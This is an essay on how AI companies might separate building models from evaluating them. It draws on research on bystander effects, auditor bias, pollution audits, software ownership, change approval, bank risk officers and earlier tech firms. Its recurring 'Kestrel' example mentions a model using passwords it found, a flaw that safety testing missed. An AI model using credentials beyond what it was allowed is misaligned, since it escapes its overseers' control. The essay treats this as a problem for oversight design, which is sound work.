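These are the chances that a particular person reports, but the man having the seizure needs only one person to report. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and act independently, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%, almost the same as for a single listener. But the group is slower. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener had about an even chance of having helped, while a group of five had no chance. This evidence suggests that sharing a duty mostly delays the report. In an AI company, a late report can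 be as bad as no report, since one that arrives the day after a launch can't delay the launch.

The calculation may also overstate how reliably groups report problems, because the students couldn't see one another. Colleagues in an office can see that nobody else looks worried, and each may take the others' calm as a sign that there is nothing to report.

Many of the students who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Those in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening but that it had made no difference to them. If that is typical, a company can't find out by asking its staff whether shared ownership makes them passive.

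Darley and Latané led five women to believe that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, and all five reported the seizure. This result doesn't support the idea that people hold back most when an expert is present, as an engineer might leave a worry about a model to the safety team, but five people are too few to settle the question.

Later experiments found a smaller effect on average. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If willingness to help follows a bell curve, that would lower a 50% chance of helping to roughly 36%. On the same assumption, the drop from 85% to 31% in the 1968 experiment is about 1.5 standard deviations.

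The effect was weaker in situations that people saw as dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, but many warning signs in AI development are unclear. On the other hand, the effect was also weaker among people who weren't strangers, and members of a product team know each other.

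The lone listeners had nobody to leave the problem to. A company could recreate this in a large team by naming, for each kind of problem, one person who must report it. That seems a sensible inference from the bystander experiments, though they didn't test it.

### When nobody feels decisive

Unlike a bystander, who knows that getting help will make a difference, an engineer may think that a model will ship even if they refuse to approve it. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) studied what people do when they have this excuse.

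Their 252 participants, mostly university students, could each take €10 or refuse it to save the life of a mouse. In one condition, 124 people decided alone, each about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, all at the same time, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, and if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. (The mice were healthy animals that a laboratory had bred and didn't need. It would otherwise have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

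A member of a group could save the mice only if the other seven also refused the money. If each of them had a 20% chance of taking it, all seven would refuse $0.8^7$, or 21%, of the time, and if each had a 40% chance, only 3% of the time. A member could therefore tell herself that the mice would die whatever she did. A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone, although a decisive refusal in a group saved eight mice instead of one. People who thought their choice was unlikely to be decisive were more likely to take the money. The later journal version, by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), reports the same main result.

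Every mouse in the group condition died, but most would have died even if people were no more selfish in groups than alone, because one member taking the money was enough to kill the group's mice. If 20% of people would take the money when deciding alone, and they behaved the same way in groups of eight, at least one member would take it in $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, of groups.

Falk and Szech found the same pattern when the choice was between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In some of these groups, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Those who went first gave about as often as people who decided alone, but once somebody had taken the money, hardly anyone after them gave, which was reasonable because the group's donation was already lost. When the experimenters repeated the experiment, people in groups became more selfish, while people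 deciding alone on average did not. Something similar could happen over a series of releases if staff learn from the early ones that their objections don't change anything.

A rule that lets one person out of eight determine the outcome resembles a divided safety check more than a release decision. Few companies would release a model because one person out of eight wanted to, but when eight people each check a part of the model, one skimped check is enough to let a flaw through. Someone who expects a colleague to skimp has less reason to be careful herself. Giving each of the eight a veto would remove the excuse that the model would have shipped anyway.

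The participants were also anonymous and couldn't talk to each other. Reviewers at a company can argue, persuade one another or resign, so an objection may still have an effect even if it doesn't stop a release.

### Judging for a client

Even an evaluator with sole responsibility for a test may favour the people she works for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five short, difficult cases for which the accepted accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors, chosen at random, read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an outside investor who might invest in the company.

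The auditors who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the accounts on average, and those who imagined working for the investor approved 21%, though whether accounts comply with the rules shouldn't depend on whom the auditor works for. Each auditor judged five cases, so the gap amounts to two extra approvals for every five auditors. It is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.037). Those who imagined working for the company also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not significant.

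The gap is perhaps surprising, because the cases were hypothetical and the auditors didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to be careful, since all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people know they are biased. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Each agent gave one valuation that both sides saw and another that only the experimenters saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated to help her client could drop the exaggeration in private.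 But the private valuations were also biased, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased assessments. The bonus was small, and a larger one might have made them think harder.

This fits what Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued earlier in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. It also weakens one of the remedies for the Kestrel case, letting the embedded evaluator send her results straight to the chief executive. That helps if she knows the flaw is serious and is afraid to say so, but much less if, after months with the team, she sincerely thinks it is minor. The chief executive would at least need to see the raw results as well as her opinion of them.

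Reporting to somebody outside the team doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Moore and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock, who found that when people must answer to someone whose preferences they know, their judgments shift towards those preferences. In another study they cite, auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. Similarly, an evaluator who answers to an eager product head may lean towards approval, and one who answers to a head of safety known to be cautious may lean towards alarm. Both are errors, though the company may prefer the second. Having the evaluator defend her conclusions to a reviewer whose opinion she can't guess might reduce this bias.

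### Changing who pays the pollution auditor

The best evidence on evaluators comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which the evaluators did their ordinary jobs and their reports had real consequences. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

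Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed an audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements.

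The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| Part of the audit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
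| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy, second year only | None | 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

The repeat readings, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks, address the problem in the economic theory that employers find it hard to tell good checking from no checking. They were usually taken at the same points in the plant within a couple of weeks of the audit, and the accuracy bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched them. Auditors therefore had no financial reason to make a plant look cleaner or dirtier than it was, unlike a sceptic who earns a bonus only when somebody cancels a release.

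Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old rules, so that they could compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent measurements. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles such as soot, and 73% of the readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, these auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

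The new rules cut that false reporting by about 80% but didn't end it. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the backchecks.

The improvement under the new rules doesn't seem to come from more honest audit firms joining the scheme. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

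This also suggests that the theory of sincere bias doesn't explain every case. A firm that reports accurately at one plant while inventing numbers at another presumably knows what it is doing, and better incentives can change its behavior. The accounting cases called for judgment, whereas someone else can measure the concentration of particles in a chimney. AI evaluation involves both measurement and judgment. Counting how often Kestrel uses a password it found is like taking a pollution reading, but deciding whether two uses in 200 runs amount to a dangerous tendency is more like the accounting cases.

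### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, though they give reasons to think that the extreme readings were genuine.

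The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but most stayed over the limits, probably because the regulator rarely took its harshest measures against a plant just over the limit. But it threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. In terms of the formula for stopping a release, the new rules improved reporting, and pollution fell where the regulator was likely to act on the reports.

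### Why the parts don't come separately

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, backchecks or the accuracy bonus. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If someone checked the readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs still has a reason to skip the laboratory work.

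The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which gives a partial clue to its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. Plants under the old rules showed no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed that winter could explain the jump.

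The combined effect matters for AI companies because a reorganisation usually changes only some of these parts. Duflo and colleagues quote a former Indian environment minister, who complained about another kind of environmental report that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report". The embedded evaluator in the Kestrel case is in much the same position, since the head of the team writes her performance review. Moving her under a head of safety changes who assigns her work and sets her pay. It doesn't add backchecks or a reward for accuracy, and the results from Gujarat don't show how much the move would achieve without them. She may also have been more honest than the Gujarat auditors to begin with, because she is a salaried employee, not an outside firm competing for clients on price.

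An AI company could copy backchecks fairly easily. A second group could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests without telling her which ones. If she had skewed five results, the chance that the reruns would include at least one of them is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. For ten skewed results, it is 89%. Ordinary variation between runs would sometimes make an honest evaluator look wrong, so the company would need enough runs to distinguish skewed results from chance.

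Rerunning a test doesn't show whether it was the right test. The Gujarat regulator had already listed the pollutants, and an auditor could measure them in about a day without knowing much about the plant. In the Kestrel case, the separate safety department missed the flaw because its test machine contained no passwords. A second group using the same machine would also have missed it and certified the department's report as accurate. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for longer than a year where she needs time to learn a client's business. Similarly, someone outside an AI company's product team could assign each evaluator to the team for two or three years and then reassign her.

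## Statistical studies of software companies and banks

The researchers in Gujarat could assign auditors to plants at random, but researchers cannot do the same with reporting lines at Microsoft or Citigroup. Statistical studies of large companies therefore have to compare arrangements the companies chose themselves. These studies cover thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs, but companies that organise themselves differently usually differ in other ways too, and any of those differences might explain the results.

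### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

Conway's readers had believed for decades that an organisation's structure affects the software it produces. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested this on Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system, which consisted of 3,404 binaries (compiled files that each contain a program or part of one) and more than 50 million lines of code. The researchers tried to predict which binaries would fail in the first six months after release, using only information about who had edited the code and their positions in the company's structure.

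The study used eight measures. One is the number of engineers who edited a binary and still work at the company. Another, "depth of master ownership", is the level in the hierarchy of the lowest manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. A level further down should be better, because it means one small group did most of the work. A third is the number of divisions that each made more than 10% of the edits, where fewer should be better. In the study's worked example, 32 engineers edit a binary 250 times. One junior manager's group makes 190 of the edits, or 76%, so the binary has a clear owner. The three divisions make 200, 40 and 10 edits, so two of them pass the 10% mark.

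Nagappan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a random two thirds of the binaries, used it to classify the rest as failure-prone or not, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They measured the model's precision (the share of the binaries it flagged that were failure-prone) and recall (the share of failure-prone binaries that it flagged). For comparison, they also built models from measures that software engineers use more often.

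| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| How much the code had changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

If 100 binaries were failure-prone, the organisational model would correctly identify 84 of them and wrongly flag about 13 others. The model based on bugs found before release would identify only 63. Having few known bugs was therefore weaker evidence of a binary's reliability than having a simple organisational structure behind it, perhaps because a binary can have few known bugs when nobody has looked hard for them.

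The result is impressive, but it is a prediction, so it doesn't show that Microsoft could have improved a binary by reorganising the people who worked on it. A difficult or important binary probably attracts engineers from more divisions and also fails more often, whoever works on it. Nagappan and colleagues compared the organisational model with the complexity model but did not hold complexity constant while the organisation varied. One of their eight organisational measures is the number of edits, which is also part of the rival model based on how much the code had changed. Some of the organisational model's success may therefore have little to do with organisation. The accuracy figures are for all eight measures together, so they don't show how much any one of them matters.

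Nagappan and colleagues favour an explanation based on knowledge and coordination. An average of 31 engineers worked on the Vista version of each binary inherited from an earlier Windows release, and only 2 of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003.

Merged roles could raise or lower these measures. If a small team like the one that built Codex makes most of the edits to its code, that code has a clear owner. But if people follow Anthropic's advice to recruits and pick up whatever urgent work they see, many of them will edit code they don't know well.

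### Owners and occasional contributors

A later Microsoft study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), examined ownership more directly. It measured what share of the work on a software component came from its main contributor, and how many people with little experience of the component had also changed it. In both Windows Vista and Windows 7, these measures were related to faults found before release and failures after it. Components without a clear owner were more likely to have defects.

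The relationship between code ownership and software quality is less dependable outside Microsoft. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, compared Vista with two open-source projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox. They found the relationship in all three, but its strength varied between projects that developed software in different ways. Foucault and colleagues later repeated the analysis on open-source software, and their results raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality in general.

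One possible reason is that many open-source projects let strangers propose changes but have an experienced developer review each one first. If the reviewer catches the stranger's mistakes, it matters less that the stranger doesn't know the code. None of these studies tested that explanation. If it is right, good review can partly make up for ownership being spread across many people.

The Windows results are not evidence against separate evaluators, because Nagappan and colleagues counted the people who edited the code. If Microsoft had added an independent tester who reported problems and edited nothing, none of the eight measures would have changed. A company can give one small team clear ownership of a model and still have somebody else evaluate it. Microsoft had a central security organisation while its engineers were building Vista, so comparing binaries within Vista can't show what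 would have happened without one.

### Approval by outsiders

The DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA), which surveys software professionals, has studied who should approve software changes before they go live. Some companies require approval from a senior manager or a change approval board, a committee that reviews proposed changes from many teams. Others let a colleague on the same team approve changes.

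In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) analysed the surveys from 2014 to 2017 and found that teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in service, was no better or worse. Forsgren and her co-authors concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, the 2019 survey again produced no evidence that formal outside review is associated with fewer failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* gives another often-repeated result, that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That figure is partly circular, since DORA counts slow delivery as low performance and waiting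 for approval slows delivery.

DORA's surveys provide the strongest statistical case for letting builders check their own work. They cover many organisations, and the finding has recurred over several years. DORA also offers a plausible explanation, which its survey data supported. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to break something and harder to untangle when they do.

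But if outside approval leads to large batches, and large batches cause failures, teams with outside approval should have a higher failure rate. Forsgren, Humble and Kim found no difference. Reviewers may catch some bad changes while the larger batches cancel the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of changes fail without outside approval, that larger batches raise this to 12.5%, and that reviewers stop a fifth of the bad changes. The failure rate would return to 10%, and a survey would find no correlation even though the reviews prevented failures. A company that could get the same review without the delay would have fewer failures.

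The direction of causation is also uncertain. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* opposes approval boards but acknowledges that some companies set them up after a series of failed deployments. DORA likewise describes companies that respond to unstable software by adding approvals. If companies with the worst software are the most likely to create a board, even an effective board might only bring them up to average.

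The surveys also rely on self-reporting. The same person typically reports both how approval works and how often changes fail, and someone who resents the approval board may remember its delays better than the problems it caught. Most people know roughly how often their team releases software, but many would have to guess what percentage of changes went wrong. Random errors in those guesses make a real correlation look weaker, so a finding of "no correlation" is less convincing for failure rates than for speed. Surveys remain a reasonable way to compare many companies that would never share their incident logs, and nobody has shown that DORA's respondents are systematically wrong. Still, there is strong commercial interest in the conclusion. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) also linked effective change management to automation and less rigid approval, and both companies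 sell automation tools.

Even taken at face value, the surveys don't support letting an engineer approve her own change. DORA recommends that a colleague review it, partly because regulators often require approval from someone other than the author. It also recommends automated tests that stop bad changes. These practices are closer to having an evaluator within the team than to having no evaluator.

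### Risk managers at banks

Banks have a similar problem with their traders. A trader can earn large bonuses from a bet that makes a little money in most years and loses a huge amount in a bad one. Banks employ risk managers partly to prevent such bets. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied whether American banks with stronger risk managers had smaller disasters.

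They read the public filings of 72 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the assets in the American banking system, and scored each company's risk management from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
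- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, weights the six facts so that a single score captures as much of their variation as possible. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, Citigroup scored 0.48 and JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18.

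Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7%. Banks with a score one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk during it, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in different years from 1995 to 2010. A rise of one standard deviation in a bank's score was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year. A reduction of that size would bring an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days down to about 4.1%, which is useful but not enough to save a bank about to fail.

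A rival explanation is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management for the next decade and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did, so some banks just seem to be bolder than others.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes any lasting difference in appetite for risk, but a bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which shouldn't reflect changes in that bank's own appetite for risk. The association with lower tail risk remained. The method isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size may have made other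 changes at the same time, especially after a 1999 law relaxed limits on their activities. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, which seems about right.

Ellul and Yerramilli's score measures the risk officer's standing and the board's attention, but not whom the risk officer reports to. Having a risk officer did not set a bank apart, since every bank in the sample had one by 2008, but only about a third of those officers were among the five best-paid executives. An outsider applying the same test to an AI company would ask about the rank and pay of the head of safety, and how often a board committee meets to discuss safety. Which of these matters most is less clear. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with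 the board's oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a significant effect alone.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared how 372 American banks were run in 2006 with the banks' share returns and profits from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, while banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

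This is the closest statistical evidence on whether a separate safety function needs a reporting line that bypasses the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth and a risk officer who wants restraint have conflicting interests, so the risk officer shouldn't depend on the chief executive. However, the reporting result probably rests on far fewer than 372 banks, since only 49 had a chief risk officer on the executive board. Banks that let the risk officer bypass the chief executive may also be unusually careful in general, and that caution could explain the result.

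Both bank studies found that risk management was associated with how banks fared in the crisis, but they differ on some details. Ellul and Yerramilli's score is higher if a bank's risk officer is an executive. Aebi and colleagues found that, apart from reporting lines, most measures of risk management had no significant relation to performance. They also found that banks with more independent boards did no better, and on some measures worse, possibly because those boards had pushed for higher returns before the crisis. Reporting to the board may not help a risk officer much if the board wants the same risks as the chief executive.

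Both studies also depend heavily on one crisis. All the banks faced the same housing collapse at the same time, so 372 banks are far from 372 independent tests of risk management. Aebi and colleagues point out that a forceful risk officer could have cost shareholders money during the boom. A study that ended in 2006 might have found that these officers were a waste of money.

Later rules for large American banks required a risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so a company need not choose between the two. But requiring the post may not give its holder any power. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a study of those rules, raises the possibility that banks could comply while treating the rules as a nuisance.

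### Changes that a company can't take back

The software surveys and the bank studies measure different kinds of failure, which could explain why outside approval seems to do nothing for software while powerful risk managers seem to help banks. The software surveys use the change fail rate, which counts a broken button and a leaked customer database as one failure each. The bank studies use tail risk, which measures how bad the worst days are. A reviewer who let through every broken button and stopped the one leak would hardly affect the change fail rate, but would save the company from serious harm.

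Approval boards and bank risk departments also do different work. A board member may see only a description of a change, and DORA warns that people so far from the work may not understand what the change will do. A bank's risk department has its own staff and can study the bank's positions itself. A safety department that runs its own tests on a model is more like the risk department, provided it gets access to the right version.

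The most important difference is whether the company can undo a mistake. Outside review is worthwhile when the expected damage it prevents is greater than the cost of the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of routine software changes are bad, a reviewer would catch a fifth of those, and each bad change does $1,000 of damage before the team reverses it. Review then saves $20 per change on average, so it isn't worth a delay that costs $500. Suppose instead that a new model has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, but would do $100 million of damage before anyone could stop it. A reviewer who still catches only a fifth of the problems would save $200,000 on average, which would justify a delay costing $100,000.

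Withdrawing a model is often harder than withdrawing a software update. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people have copies. A company that runs the model on its own machines can switch it off, but it can't undo a cyberattack that the model has already helped with. The company may also take much longer to notice the problem than it would a website outage, which customers report within minutes, because a criminal who gets good advice from a model has no reason to report it.

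DORA's argument about batches is also weaker here, because a new model is already one very large change and skipping the outside review wouldn't split it into small ones. The argument does apply to much of the other work at AI companies, such as changes to menus, billing or response speed, where a colleague's review and good automated tests are probably enough.

DORA suggests that teams identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny, and that an approval board still weigh in when speed conflicts with business risk. An AI company could follow that advice by having someone outside the team review every new model. Changes that look routine are harder to handle. Kestrel's overnight feature seemed routine to the engineers who built it. If the builders alone decide which changes are high-risk, the outside reviewer won't see the dangerous ones they miss.

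## How earlier technology firms divided building from checking

Technology firms had to decide who could approve a change, and who could stop one, long before AI companies did. Bell Labs, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Boeing did this differently. These firms aren't a representative sample. Outsiders know a lot about Boeing and Facebook because something went badly wrong and investigators or journalists obtained internal documents. Much of what outsiders know about Google and Microsoft comes from the firms' own accounts of methods they were pleased with.

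### Bell Labs: one title, separate departments

Bell Labs, the research and development company of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, opened in 1925. Its "members of technical staff" included physicists, mathematicians and engineers, but not the technicians who assisted them. People with this title did different jobs. Mervin Kelly, one of the laboratory's leaders, told the Royal Society in 1950 that separate groups did research, worked out what the telephone network needed, and developed particular pieces of equipment. Western Electric, another AT&T company, then manufactured the equipment.

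Bell Labs also had a quality assurance department, where Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out rules for Western Electric's inspectors. An inspector tested a random sample from each batch, and if more than a set number of items were faulty, the factory had to inspect the whole batch. If the inspector tests 100 items and accepts the batch when no more than two are faulty, a batch with 1% faulty items passes about 92% of the time, and a batch with 5% passes about 12%. The inspector doesn't have to argue about whether three faulty items are too many, because the rule sets the limit in advance.

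Jack Morton, who led the effort to turn the transistor into a product, argued that two groups that depend on each other should share either a boss or a building, but not both. Bell Labs accordingly placed some of its development engineers in Western Electric's factories but kept them on its own staff. This arrangement resembles the suggestion that Kestrel's evaluator sit with the product team but answer to the head of safety.

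Sampling catches items that differ from the rest of the batch, but it can't catch a mistake in the design. On 15 January 1990, a few years after AT&T lost its monopoly, a fault in recently updated switching software blocked about half the calls on its long-distance network for nine hours. The switches all ran the same software, so inspecting more of them wouldn't have helped. Copies of an AI model are also identical. Bell Labs developed most of its methods when AT&T had no serious competitor, so nobody had to worry that a rival would launch first.

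### Google: merged research, separate reliability engineers

Google went much further in merging research with product work. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes how a single team typically explored an idea, wrote the software and helped run the resulting service. Researchers usually wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day, because an elaborate prototype would have delayed the launch.

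Spector and colleagues, who all worked at Google, credit this approach with some important successes. Product-focused engineering teams produced MapReduce and Bigtable, systems for processing and storing huge amounts of data that also counted as new research. Researchers built Google Translate and kept running it. Engineers began YouTube's recommendation system, then handed it to a research team that tried a different and perhaps deeper method. Google published 13 research papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011, but the company also grew enormously in those years, so the increase doesn't show that merging the roles made anyone more productive.

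They also admit that people who work close to a product can miss new developments elsewhere, and that the arrangement probably favours small improvements over radical ones. Conway's argument implies much the same risk of missing developments for an embedded evaluator.

However, the people who built a service did not have sole control over its releases. Google also employs site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running and have their own managers. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on this work, describes the resulting conflict. Google judges developers largely on how fast they deliver new features and SREs on how reliable the service is, so developers want to release more often and SREs less often. Each group also knows things that the other doesn't. Left to themselves, they might reach a compromise that reflects only who negotiates better.

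Google's solution is the error budget. A product manager sets a target for a service, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, which over 30 days comes to

$$30 \times 24 \times 60 \times 0.001 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

of downtime. An automatic monitoring system measures how much of it the service has used. While some budget remains, developers can keep releasing new versions. Once they have spent it, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable. In practice Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working.

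*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample written policy for a team running an invented mobile game. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them, which is its error budget. If it fails more, the team stops all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. The team must also produce a written investigation of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget (200 failed requests). If people disagree about the calculation or about what to do, the chief technology officer decides. Another Google policy, described by Google Cloud, works in stages. An automated alert first warns the SREs, who ask the developers for help if they need it. If the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause, the SREs block releases.

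In terms of the earlier formula for stopping a release, the monitoring system finds and reports the problem. No engineer has to give her manager bad news, and nobody has to decide under pressure whether the problem is serious enough to stop the release. According to Google, developers also start asking for more testing when the budget runs low, because they don't want to lose their next launch. But Google adds that all this depends on the SREs having the authority to stop launches.

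The error budget rule may matter more than the SREs. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* argues that an error budget can work without a separate SRE team if developers and the product owner follow it. This is a trade publication's opinion, not a test result. Teams can also avoid the rule's limits by loosening their target, which Google says a team may choose to do if it struggles to launch new features. This is sensible if the target was stricter than users needed, but a team that does it whenever it runs out of budget is not really bound by the rule. The published policies also don't show how often SREs have stopped a launch.

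Error budgets suit harms that are easy to count and roughly equal in size. Like DORA's change fail rate, an error count can give a missing profile picture and a leak of private contacts the same weight, though Google says that only the leak would justify taking the whole service down. Error budgets also suit Google because it bears much of the cost of an outage. Google calculates that raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 for a service with $1 million in revenue. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the AI company's monitoring system may record the request as successful.

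### Microsoft: a final review and its later history

Software can be insecure for years before anyone attacks it, so security flaws are harder to count than outages. After computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told employees in 2002 to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The process that followed became the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes it from inside the company.

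Under the SDL, a central security team assigned each product team an adviser when planning began. The adviser, known at Microsoft as a "security buddy", stayed with the project until release. The product team then worked out how an attacker might harm each component, reviewed its own code and ran security tests. Two to six months before the software was due to be finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review.

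Besides running tests, the reviewers re-examined bugs that had first been labelled as security problems and later judged harmless. A reviewer who reopened Kestrel's "credential issue found and fixed" would have seen that the only evidence for the fix was 50 clean runs. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, Lipner and Howard wanted the product team to correct its cause as well as the flaws themselves.

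It is less clear who could stop a release. Lipner and Howard write that the review was a way to give the product team and top management an overall picture of the software's security, and "not simply a pass/fail exercise." O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, a chapter of a later book about the SDL, states more firmly that a product must pass the review before it ships, though someone then evaluates how serious a failure is. If the adviser and the product team couldn't agree, executives decided. The privacy rule was more definite. Microsoft required a privacy adviser's final approval before any public release of a project in the highest-risk category.

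Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, its first operating system to go through most of the SDL, than for Windows 2000 over the same length of time. It issued only one for the new system's web server in the two years after release. Lipner and Howard say it was too early for firm conclusions. Microsoft had also trained its engineers and bought better tools at about the same time, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of the independent review. Still, Lipner and Howard report that the review significantly affected the default settings that Windows Server 2003 shipped with, which suggests that its findings led to changes.

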